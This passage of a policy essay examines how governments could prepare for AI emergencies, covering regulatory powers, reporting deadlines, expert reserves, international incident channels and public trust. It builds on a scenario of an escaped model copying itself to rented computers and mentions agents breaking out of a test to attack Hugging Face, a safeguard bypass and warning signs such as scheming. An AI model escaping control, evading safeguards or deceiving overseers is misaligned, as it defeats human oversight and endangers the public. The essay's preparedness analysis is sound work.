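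They also argued in April that people who want stricter rules should still support the milder ones, because a moratorium or a treaty had no realistic chance soon. The Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A treaty may still be a long way off, but the range of laws Congress might pass has probably widened.

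The case for almost unlimited spending rests on an expected-value calculation. Winter and Bullock say that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still justify its cost a thousand times over. For a measure costing $100 million, that would require a benefit of $2 trillion in the other 5% of cases ($100 million × 1,000 ÷ 0.05). A transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is worth far more than that, but a single measure would have to secure $2 trillion of that value, and "some positive impact" could be much smaller. The calculation also compares each measure with doing nothing, even though the same experts and legislative time could go to a better one.

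Winter and Bullock recommend reporting and transparency rules, whistleblower protection, information-sharing, flexible definitions, model testing, better security for model weights and more expert staff. They also want Congress to leave state AI laws in place until it has a federal framework to replace them. An official who had all of this would understand the escaped model much better on the first morning, but might still have no power to stop it. Asking Congress for that power during the crisis would be a poor plan, since Winter and Bullock note that it enacted only 27 bills in 2023. Legislators could fill part of the gap by adopting another of their suggestions, a statutory version of the if-then commitments that some AI companies have made.

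### Four objections

Libertarian critics worry that a regulator with strong powers will see reasons to use them everywhere. Winter and Bullock accept that they can't promise new authority will never be abused, or that everyone will agree on when strict regulation has become necessary. But they think keeping regulators weak is a short-sighted way to prevent over-regulation, and would rely instead on oversight by elected politicians. They also say their measures are hard to abuse. Reporting duties could become onerous, and loose whistleblower rules could help employees take trade secrets, but careful drafting should limit both. Bullock adds that companies might prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. These arguments work for the measures they list mainly because none of them gives a regulator strong powers, and they would not be enough to justify a power to shut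 down models.

Flexibility can also weaken democratic legitimacy. An agency that skips public consultation can change its rules quickly, but the public loses a chance to object. The Supreme Court has also recently limited how much rule-making Congress may delegate. Winter and Bullock agree that legitimacy matters even more for AI than elsewhere, because powerful AI could tilt the balance between the state and the individual. They reply that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic, undemocratic action at the last minute, such as putting all advanced AI development into a secret national project. That is plausible, but it assumes that preparation makes leaders more restrained, when better information and staff could also help a government run the secret project.

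The same staff and powers might also help a government entrench itself or punish its opponents. Winter and Bullock take this risk most seriously, and would require governments to use only AI systems that follow the law. Officials would test whether a system refuses illegal orders, and legislation would ban government use of systems that fail. They also argue that many measures protect citizens without making it much easier for a government to threaten them. For example, an agency that becomes very good at safety tests is unlikely to use that skill for oppression.

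Others think companies and private regulators could do most of the governing. Dean Ball has proposed a private system for frontier AI, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a market of competing regulators. Winter and Bullock agree that private bodies are more flexible and can draw on the developers' own experts. But they reply that both proposals depend on a capable government office to license the private regulators and remove the bad ones. A group of companies also can't force a defector to follow its standard, and companies answer to shareholders before the public. Liability for harm brings their interests closer to the public's, but courts have to enforce it. The need for government is Winter and Bullock's most convincing point, because the rival proposals already include it.

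### Leaving out emergency powers

The danger of abuse is also why Winter and Bullock don't propose a large expansion of emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They know that a runaway AI or an engineered disease would call for quick executive action. But they point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted on safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. To Winter and Bullock, the government seemed to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic for a legal position in a contract negotiation. They admit that in a real emergency one might want officials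 to be able to take the same steps.

Events in June showed that a government can have such powers even when a new law omits them. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he gave no reason, and the requirement applied "until further notice". The company disabled both models for everybody that night. *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (Dasgupta, 2026) identifies the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, which officials normally use for goods such as advanced chips.

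Anthropic believed the export restrictions were prompted by a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said that the weaknesses it exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the government's concerns. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review.

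The order stopped two leading models within hours, under rules not written for AI. It had no stated trigger, no expiry date and no evident outside check. A statute with all three would have been easier to defend and to contest, whether or not the official concern was justified. Winter and Bullock's worry about abuse is a good reason not to add unlimited powers, and also a reason to limit the powers that officials can already improvise.

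### How a definition ages

Laws on advanced AI have to define which models they cover, and Winter and Bullock use California's SB 1047 to show how quickly such a definition can become outdated. The bill, which the state legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched leading reasoning models. DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. Winter and Bullock say this would have made the cost threshold more or less obsolete within months. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill, so they would let an agency define the covered models and update the definition.

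The $6 million leaves out earlier experiments and the extra training that produced R1, but the full training cost would probably still have been below the threshold. Missing one strong model wouldn't have made the bill obsolete, because it would still have covered the more expensive models that the largest American developers were building. R1's reasoning ability also doesn't show that it posed the catastrophic risks the bill was about.

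Giving an agency the power to change the number may not have solved the problem. To cover R1, the regulator would have had to lower the threshold below $6 million, which would have brought in many small companies. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to assure start-ups that this wouldn't happen. The final bill also had a computing-power threshold that a state agency could have reset from 2027, but the fixed cost threshold would have applied alongside it. The example is therefore stronger evidence against using cost as the measure than against having the legislature set the threshold. A regulator would have needed permission to switch to another measure, such as what a model can do in tests.

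The European Union's AI Act is a clearer case of a law ageing. Officials can update parts of it, but it is built around models that companies put on the market. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so specialists doubt that it covers the incident. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a European Commission official saying that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide. Legislators expected to update the Act's thresholds, but the difficulty came from an assumption about when a model becomes dangerous.

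### The powers that exist now

The EU has the strongest AI-specific powers in this comparison. The Commission gained them on 2 August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The European Commission's *Article 91* lets officials request information from the company that provides a general-purpose model. *Article 92* lets them evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code, if the information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 93* lets them ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

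So far the Commission has stayed on the first step. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, and ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Brussels had learned of some of these incidents from the press. Uuk describes an open letter urging the EU to escalate to evaluations, market removal and fines where needed. These steps suit a company that still controls its product. For the model on rented computers, a recall request would go to a developer who has already lost control of it, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over the firm that rents out the machines.

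American federal policy is mostly voluntary. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), this does not authorise compulsory licensing. A threshold that officials set through classified tests can keep up with the technology, but outsiders can't easily judge whether it is sensible.

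The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the new cybersecurity clearinghouse. A president can sign or revoke an executive order quickly. An earlier plan to make developers report their safety tests under the Defense Production Act lapsed after President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025.

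| Power | Who decides | What they can do | Trigger | End or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve loans since 2010 | Fed Board, with Treasury approval | Lend through broad programmes | "Unusual and exigent circumstances" | Reports to Congress |
| Export-control letter, June 2026 | Commerce secretary | Require a licence for foreign users | None stated | "Until further notice" |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director picks the models | Examine a model if its developer agrees | Cyber ability above a set threshold | A president can revoke it |
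| EU AI Act | European Commission | Demand information and access, seek withdrawal, fine | Doubts about compliance, or systemic risk | EU courts can review fines |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Winter and Bullock consider publication a reasonable second best, since states generally can't process secret reports securely. SB 53 also includes a modest safeguard against becoming outdated. A state department reviews its definitions every year and recommends changes, which the legislature can accept or ignore. Neither law gives an official the power to shut down an escaped model.

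### Naming a lead body

By the summer of 2026 the NSA, the Treasury, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and Commerce all had some part in American AI emergencies. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate them, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a senior Pentagon official and the head of the federal personnel office as his deputies. The group has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. Its reported charter covers whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), it will also consider how the government could respond better under its existing authorities.

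Having one person to call is an improvement, and Clayton's intelligence role should help him learn of trouble early. But the White House has published few details, and nothing announced so far gives him the power to order a shutdown or the money to pay for one. Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the initiative has no durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. The initiative reports to the president and his chief of staff, so the checks on it are mostly inside the White House. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a separate Justice Department group, announced on 5 November, that will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

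A coordinator without powers can still save hours by knowing who has those powers. For the model on rented computers, Clayton could ask Commerce to restrict the developer and the Justice Department to open a criminal case within the day. Neither step would switch off the machines, which belong to a foreign company. To get them switched off, he would need an official in the other country who has a similar power and knows he might call.

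## Expertise, communication channels and trust

Clayton's call to a foreign official would achieve little if his staff could not explain the evidence, if nobody answered, or if the official thought the Americans were lying. Expertise, channels and trust take different amounts of time to build and are lost in different ways, and spending money builds expertise much more directly than trust.

### Experts on the payroll

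Governments hire experts to judge evidence quickly. In the rented-computers case, someone has to work out where the unexplained copy came from, then convince a minister who may have to defend an expensive order. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed at all times takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or five or six allowing for leave and training. A government that wants a model specialist, a security investigator and a cloud engineer at their desks around the clock needs 15 to 18 people for that alone.

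Britain could probably find the experts it needs. AISI started with £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Congress let CAISI's forerunner spend up to $10 million in 2024, less than an eighth of the $84 million a year that Watney thinks CAISI needs for its present tasks. Both institutes mainly test models, which teaches their staff how models behave. But even a large testing staff may include nobody who has traced a copy of a model through a foreign company's servers.

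Building a team takes years, even with enough funding. If an institute hires 20 people a year and loses a fifth of its staff each year, it has 49 people after three years and 67 after five, and it can never exceed 100 (20 ÷ 0.2). If it loses only a tenth each year, it has 82 after five years, so better pay for existing staff may do as much as a recruitment drive. The skill of investigating an incident lasts much longer than knowledge of particular models, which goes out of date within months.

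Headcount is a poor measure of a response team's readiness, and a blind test is better. Someone outside the team could plant a harmless model on a rented server, then record how long the team takes to identify it and whether it names the right cause.

Experts can also be right and have no influence, as happened with the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The London policy institute Chatham House recommended in March 2026 that governments give AI security institutes a formal role in crisis response, place their staff close to political power and settle disputes with rival agencies beforehand. However, companies give the institutes early access to models partly because the institutes cannot punish them, so they may share less with a body whose finding could trigger a shutdown.

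### Reserve corps and emergency teams

A reserve of outside experts looks like a way around slow hiring. A government can vet and train them, pay them a small retainer and call them up only in a crisis. In a 2022 post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, Jan Kulveit argued for standing emergency teams. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had helped to run a forecasting group during COVID-19. He argued that a few short periods may matter far more than the years around them, and that some of them are easiest to influence while they are happening, which favours people who have organised in advance.

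The resulting project, ALERT, was to be a team of reservists for major crises that others neglected. According to a post by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, ALERT's backers looked for a founder in 2022, but the project never launched, and the full funding went to Dendritic, a group that planned early warning and surge capacity for biological catastrophes. The forecaster Nuño Sempere was then raising money for a similar team. His group, Sentinel, went on to publish regular surveys of global risks.

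Marie Davidsen Buhl, who wrote the post, considered building reserve capacity herself but put the idea aside. Earlier attempts had struggled, a team might need a track record before anyone trusted it in a crisis, and it was hard to say in advance what should trigger a call-up. She preferred a group that would analyse scenarios and run simple exercises, starting with a pilot costing about $16,000 in salaries, and thought it might manage reservists later. Her reasons are informed opinion, based on perhaps 20 hours of research and conversations with people who knew the field better. One failed search for a founder could also have many causes.

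Still, the trust problem suggests that a reserve needs ordinary work between crises. The European Union has built this into its Cybersecurity Reserve, which pays private security firms in advance to respond to attacks. If no large attack comes, governments can use the prepaid services for preparedness work such as security testing, so the firms stay in practice and the money isn't wasted.

Reserves are most likely to fail when the reservists' employers are in the same crisis. Suppose eight reservists know how to trace a copied model and a response needs three of them. If each is free half the time, independently of the others, at least three are free in about 86% of emergencies. If most of them work for AI companies dealing with the same escape, each might be free only a fifth of the time, and the figure drops to about 20%. Academics and retired engineers would be easier to reach and have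 fewer conflicts of interest, though they may know less about the newest systems. A planner can measure availability by calling up the reserve without notice and counting who is at work two hours later.

Small countries could share a team of experts. Chatham House thinks allied governments should start with the international network of AI security institutes, whose members already test models together. The World Health Organization (WHO) similarly convenes medical experts from many countries during outbreaks. But if an escaped model reached every ally in the same week, they would compete for the same few experts.

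### Why companies build too few channels

Governments usually depend on companies for the first warning that a model has gone wrong. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why companies will tend to invest too little in passing it on. A company profits from speed and market share, while a channel that limits a crisis benefits everyone, including its competitors. If a secure link costs the company 10 units and saves society 100, but the company gets only 5 of that, it won't build the link. Vague commitments also suit companies, because published triggers reduce their room to bargain with regulators and rivals. Mengesha is also first author on the study that built the matrix of scenarios and capabilities.

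Mengesha finds that the if-then commitments of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind focus on preventing harm and offer little guidance on coordinating a response when prevention fails. One crisis without an explicit trigger is a model that copies itself out of the company but cannot improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. This case is very close to that of the model on rented computers.

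Other fields solved parts of this problem by agreeing on procedures beforehand. American infrastructure sectors each have a lead agency that brings companies together. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an incident. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks by a deadline. These arrangements took decades of practice. AI harms also cross categories more easily than nuclear accidents do, and the time available to respond may be shorter.

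Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Staff would compare the plans to look for conflicts, such as a cloud provider intending to wait for a court order while the developer assumes that the provider will act at once. Good plans could earn lighter regulation or access to public computing, and companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when a declared trigger was met.

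The registry is built from scenario plans, but much of its value would carry over to other crises, since officials would learn whom to call and how each organisation makes decisions. The bonds are a weaker idea, because a company that loses money whenever it ignores its own trigger has a reason to write triggers so narrow or vague that nobody can show they were met. The filings would also interest attackers, which is one reason the proposal would allow limits on access. Mengesha claims only that the registry would improve on uncoordinated responses, and thinks transparency might achieve a good deal even without legal force.

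### Deadlines for reporting an incident

Some rules already require companies to report AI incidents, and their deadlines vary widely. The health regulations are a useful comparison.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Developer to the European Commission | 5 days for a serious security breach, including a model's escape |
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the state emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
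| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer to the state | 72 hours |
| International Health Regulations | Government to the WHO | 24 hours after it has assessed the event |

The model on rented computers began to spread some time after hour 48, so a developer could meet the reporting deadlines in the EU code and New York's law and still report too late. California's shorter deadline would apply only if someone judged early on that lives were in immediate danger. Deadlines of several days suit regulators who want to learn from an incident, but responders trying to stop one need the company to call promptly with whatever it knows.

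The rules in the table also leave out the cloud provider, which noticed the copy first. Chatham House recommends emergency channels along the whole supply chain, including telecommunications and energy companies. Even developers may not call the government promptly. On 3 December American officials met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. These steps may help a company notice trouble, but none obliges it to tell the government.

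A reporting channel is fairly cheap and can be ready in weeks. It needs a phone number assigned to a post instead of a person, someone on duty at all hours, and a second route on a separate network. It becomes less reliable as staff change. The useful measure is the time from a test call to a conversation with someone who can make a decision. The operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline, which the two governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis, exchange test messages every hour.

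Too many reports can make a reporting channel useless. Suppose officials punish late reports but not trivial ones, so companies send 400 a year. If each takes an expert one day to check, that occupies two specialists full-time, and a serious report could wait behind dozens of minor ones. Grading reports by severity helps if the sender has an incentive to grade honestly.

### The American–Chinese incident channel

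A channel between rival governments has a narrower purpose, mainly to stop one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during their trade talks in September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place in November, while Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House had promised a meeting by November.

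It is uncertain whether that round took place, as there was no clear public confirmation of it by early December. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* said the governments had confirmed a session for the 27th. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, said Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described the dialogue as due that month.

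The channel between the US and China is still mostly a promise, and neither government has published the details that will determine its value. In Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026), Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who staffs each end. In the same article, researcher Christopher LaRoche doubts that either government could currently convince the other that AI agents found in the other's infrastructure were not a deliberate attack.

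A phone line alone doesn't solve LaRoche's problem, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call to say the attack was an accident. The call becomes informative if the caller can offer something that is hard to fake or risky to give away, such as a way to identify the escaped model, the addresses it is using or permission to shut it down. Governments would be reluctant to share these for the first time during a crisis, so their technical staff would need to agree on a format and practise with harmless examples. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before a crisis.

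Military contacts between the United States and China show how a habit of communication can break down and be rebuilt. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the line was working. Contacts have since recovered. The two countries agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, but that progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents was slow.

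The AI dialogue may depend too heavily on the trade talks that produced it. On 16 November the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. If a dispute like this suspended the trade talks, the AI dialogue might stop too, at a time when each side had more reason to suspect the other. The separate military line could then serve as a backup, if its officers know what an AI incident is. Spoken agreements could also be lost when the people who remember them leave office. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

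### Networks that formed during the crisis

In earlier crises, responders built much of their network after the emergency began. The leaders of the G20 countries first met in November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed. When the WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017, Britain's health service had never rehearsed its response to a national cyberattack. The National Audit Office found that it wasn't immediately clear who should lead, and that some staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. During COVID-19, many governments set up central links between scientists and decision-makers.

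Some networks can wait until a crisis begins, because people find each other when they have to. The financial crisis and the pandemic lasted for months or years, so a network that formed in the third week still had most of its work ahead of it. But responders mostly improvised links between institutions that already existed. G20 finance ministers had met since 1999, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had opened seven months before WannaCry. Chatham House, which studied all three crises, concludes that crises seldom produce new mechanisms and more often activate existing ones.

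The deciding factor is whether a network can form in the time the crisis allows. If officials need five days to find the right people and agree who leads, they lose almost nothing in an outbreak that lasts a year, but in the rented-computers case the delay would use up the whole period in which one order could have ended the escape. Past crises are also a biased sample, because researchers mostly study large ones, in which responders had time to organise.

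WannaCry also shows the risk of fixing the membership too early. Marcus Hutchins, a young security researcher, slowed the attack by registering a web address he found in the malware's code, which turned out to stop it from spreading. He would not have been on any official roster. Planners might do best to build a small permanent hub in advance, with a quick way for outsiders to contact it and for staff to check what they offer.

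Chatham House also proposes preparing the documents that the network will need. American officials drafted an amendment to cut hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and the draft sped up agreement. This is a counterexample to Dafoe's prediction that early blueprints will almost certainly fail. But the drafters had the advantages of known chemicals and an existing treaty, which drafters of an AI agreement lack. Chatham House suggests settling a draft's scope and main obligations first and building the rest from parts that negotiators can change to fit the crisis.

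### Trust between officials and companies

Companies are more likely to report problems to the government early when they and officials trust each other. Whether a company that discovers a model is missing calls with incomplete facts or waits for its lawyers depends on how officials treated the last company that called. Regular contact, such as joint testing, probably builds this trust over a year or two. Trust weakens when people change jobs, and one unfair punishment can destroy it. After the June export order and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a company might reasonably worry that admitting a weakness would lead to a similar order.

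American aviation offers one model for encouraging people to report mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to admit their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could fine them or take away their licences. So in 1976 the government had NASA, which had no power over pilots, start collecting confidential reports. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who report promptly, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in well over a million reports.

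An AI version of aviation's reporting system could separate the office that receives reports from the one that punishes, and protect companies that report within hours. It would work less smoothly than in aviation because there are only a handful of leading AI companies, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report wouldn't hide who sent it. Protection also needs limits, or a careless company could avoid punishment for anything by reporting it first.

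The number of reports is an ambiguous measure of whether companies trust a reporting channel, because a rise may reflect more accidents or more honesty. Reports of near misses are better evidence of trust, because a company can usually hide a near miss without anyone finding out. If officials hear only about incidents that journalists already know of, companies don't trust the channel. The opposite failure is capture, in which officials grow so close to a company that they believe its reassurances. Independent tests are the main protection against capture.

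### Trust in government

The best-known evidence on public trust comes from COVID-19. A 2022 Lancet study by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers estimated infections, including unreported ones, and the share of infected people who died. They adjusted these rates for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as season and altitude for infections and the population's age for deaths. They then used linear regression to test whether preparedness scores, health-system capacity or social conditions accounted for the remaining differences between countries.

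Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with either rate. The United States had ranked first in the best-known of them, the Global Health Security Index, shortly before the pandemic. Countries with less corruption and more trust, both in government and between people, had fewer infections. The researchers calculated that if the association were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13% (range 6% to 18%). For trust between people, the figure was about 40% (24% to 51%). Most of the variation in infections between countries remained unexplained.

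In a 2023 paper in BMJ Global Health, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the scores. They looked at excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number a country would normally have, because countries with weak health systems miss many COVID deaths. They also adjusted for age, since countries with high scores tend to have older populations and COVID-19 killed mostly old people. Suppose an old country has 200 excess deaths per 100,000 people where its age structure predicts 400, and a young country has 100 where its age structure predicts 50. The old country's rate is twice as high, but it is half what its age structure predicts, while the young country's is double.

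On this measure, countries with higher preparedness scores did better, even after the researchers adjusted for income. The result held with one set of estimates of excess deaths but not with those from the WHO or The Economist, and several of the researchers had worked on the index they were testing. The two studies also measured different things. Hospitals and laboratories might save lives without doing much to prevent infections, so trust could matter more for infections and capacity more for deaths. The first study alone does not show that preparation is useless.

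The first study also does not show that a government can reduce harm by raising trust. Suppose half of all countries have competent governments, and 10% of people in those countries catch the disease, compared with 20% in the other half. Trust is high in four fifths of the countries with competent governments and one fifth of the others. High-trust countries will then average 12% infected (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20) and low-trust countries 18%. Trust appears to cut infections by a third, but only competence affects them in this example. A campaign that persuaded people to trust an incompetent government would therefore not reduce infections.

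Planners can still use the association for prediction without knowing its cause. In a low-trust country, they can expect fewer people to follow advice, and can choose measures that rely less on it. For an attack on the power grid, that might mean protecting hospitals' supply directly instead of asking households to use less electricity. Trust between people had the larger association with infections, and it probably takes decades to change, so planners should take it as given.

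Other studies give better evidence of how governments' actions affect trust. In May 2020 the British press reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled across England during lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues, who had been surveying tens of thousands of people, found that confidence in the government then dropped in England, while confidence in the separate Scottish and Welsh governments showed no comparable fall. The study shows how quickly trust can fall, and because it compares similar countries over the same weeks, it is better evidence of causation than a ranking of 177 countries.

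Building trust is harder, and it can conflict with the immediate aim. In a 2021 experiment, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues showed Danes and Americans different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openly describing its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and didn't make people more willing to take it. A government that tells people early what it doesn't know about an escaped AI model might therefore cause more alarm at first but be more credible later.

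How much a planner should spend on public trust depends on how many people must cooperate. Millions have to change their behaviour in a pandemic, while a few companies and officials can shut down a model on rented machines without the public's help. Public trust would matter much more if officials had to cut off services for days or persuade people that a convincing video of the president was fake. The White House and the AI companies had to persuade the public on a smaller scale on 3 December, when they repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". People who trust neither the government nor the companies would need someone else to check that claim, and an independent body can do so only if it already has the experts and the access.

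## Writing plans for particular scenarios

An independent body could take several days to check a reassuring claim about cryptography. Other crises leave no time to work out a response once they begin, or require something that nobody can obtain that week. Detailed plans are worthwhile mainly for those crises, which planners can recognise by five conditions.

### Five conditions

A plan saves the time officials would otherwise spend agreeing on what to do. Suppose they need 30 minutes to confirm a report, two hours to choose a response and an hour to get a signature, a total of three and a half hours. If they have settled the response and the signature beforehand and need only ten minutes to check that the plan fits, they can act after 40 minutes. If they had only an hour to act, they would need the plan to respond in time. The time saved would matter much less for the model on rented computers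 in the worked example, which stayed in one place for 28 hours after the provider reported it.

A plan also helps when a response has many steps and none can be replaced by another. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If a team working from memory gets each of 12 steps right 95% of the time, it gets all of them right about 54% of the time (0.95¹²). If a checklist raises the rate for each step to 99%, the team gets all 12 right about 89% of the time. Where substitutes exist, a skilled team can work around a missed step.

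Some responses need equipment that takes longer to build than the crisis will last, such as a switch that disconnects one customer in a data centre and leaves the others running. Engineers can't design the switch until someone has described the situation it is for, so a rough plan has to come before the purchase.

Plans can also cover actions that nobody will authorise on the spot. An official who weighed only money would shut down a data centre whenever the chance of a real emergency, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeded the cost of the shutdown. If the shutdown costs $2 billion and the emergency would cost $100 billion, any chance above 2% is enough. But at 2%, 49 of every 50 shutdowns would be needless, and the official would have to defend each of them in public. Few people would order a shutdown alone on those odds. They might if ministers had agreed on the threshold months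 earlier and promised to support whoever applied it.

Irreversible losses make the other four conditions more serious, because a team that gets its first response wrong can't undo the damage. Missing equipment and missing authority are probably the strongest reasons for a plan. A very good team can make up some lost time or remember a forgotten step, but it can't install a switch or get a minister's consent overnight.

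### Four crises compared

The judgements in this table are illustrative.

| Condition | Loss of control | Theft of model weights | AI-assisted pandemic | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to act | Sometimes | Yes, while the copying goes on | No, usually days or weeks | Hours or days |
| Many steps, no substitutes | Yes | Few steps | Many steps, most with substitutes | Few steps |
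| Equipment needed beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Actions nobody would authorise on the spot | Yes | Some | Some | Yes |
| Losses nobody can undo | In the worst cases | Yes | Yes | Often |

Loss of control has the best claim to a detailed plan, though its speed is uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses Hemingway's phrase "Gradually, and then suddenly" and describes an overnight incident as unlikely. If that is right, a plan for the sudden phase is useless unless somebody notices the gradual one. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming and systematic deception, so that technical staff and executives can agree on responses before a system crosses a critical threshold. A planner could attach a modest step to each sign and keep the drastic steps for later.

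Theft of model weights needs two short plans, one owned by the company and one by the government. The company's plan is for interrupting the copying, which it has only minutes to do, and no government could decide that fast. Once the thief has a copy, the loss is permanent, so the government's plan deals with the consequences, such as which cloud providers to warn and how to recognise the model if it appears.

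Governments already have pandemic plans, and most of their contents would apply to a designed disease. Mengesha and colleagues found few indispensable capabilities in their biological scenarios. The AI-specific instructions might fit on one page attached to the existing plan. The developer would search its records for signs of misuse, restrict the model if necessary and send its findings to the health agency.

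A seizure of power strongly meets two of the conditions, but a government's own plan could be worthless, because whoever holds it may be the one seizing power. A useful plan would be closer to constitutional law than to emergency planning, with parliament, the courts, the armed forces and the AI companies each deciding in advance which orders they would refuse and whom they would tell.

### Published plans for loss of control

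Nearly all published work on AI response plans concerns loss of control, and much of it is groundwork for plans. According to Gruetzemacher's review of the field, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argued in 2025 that such planning is urgent and offered an initial outline, mainly of the institutions and governance a response would need.

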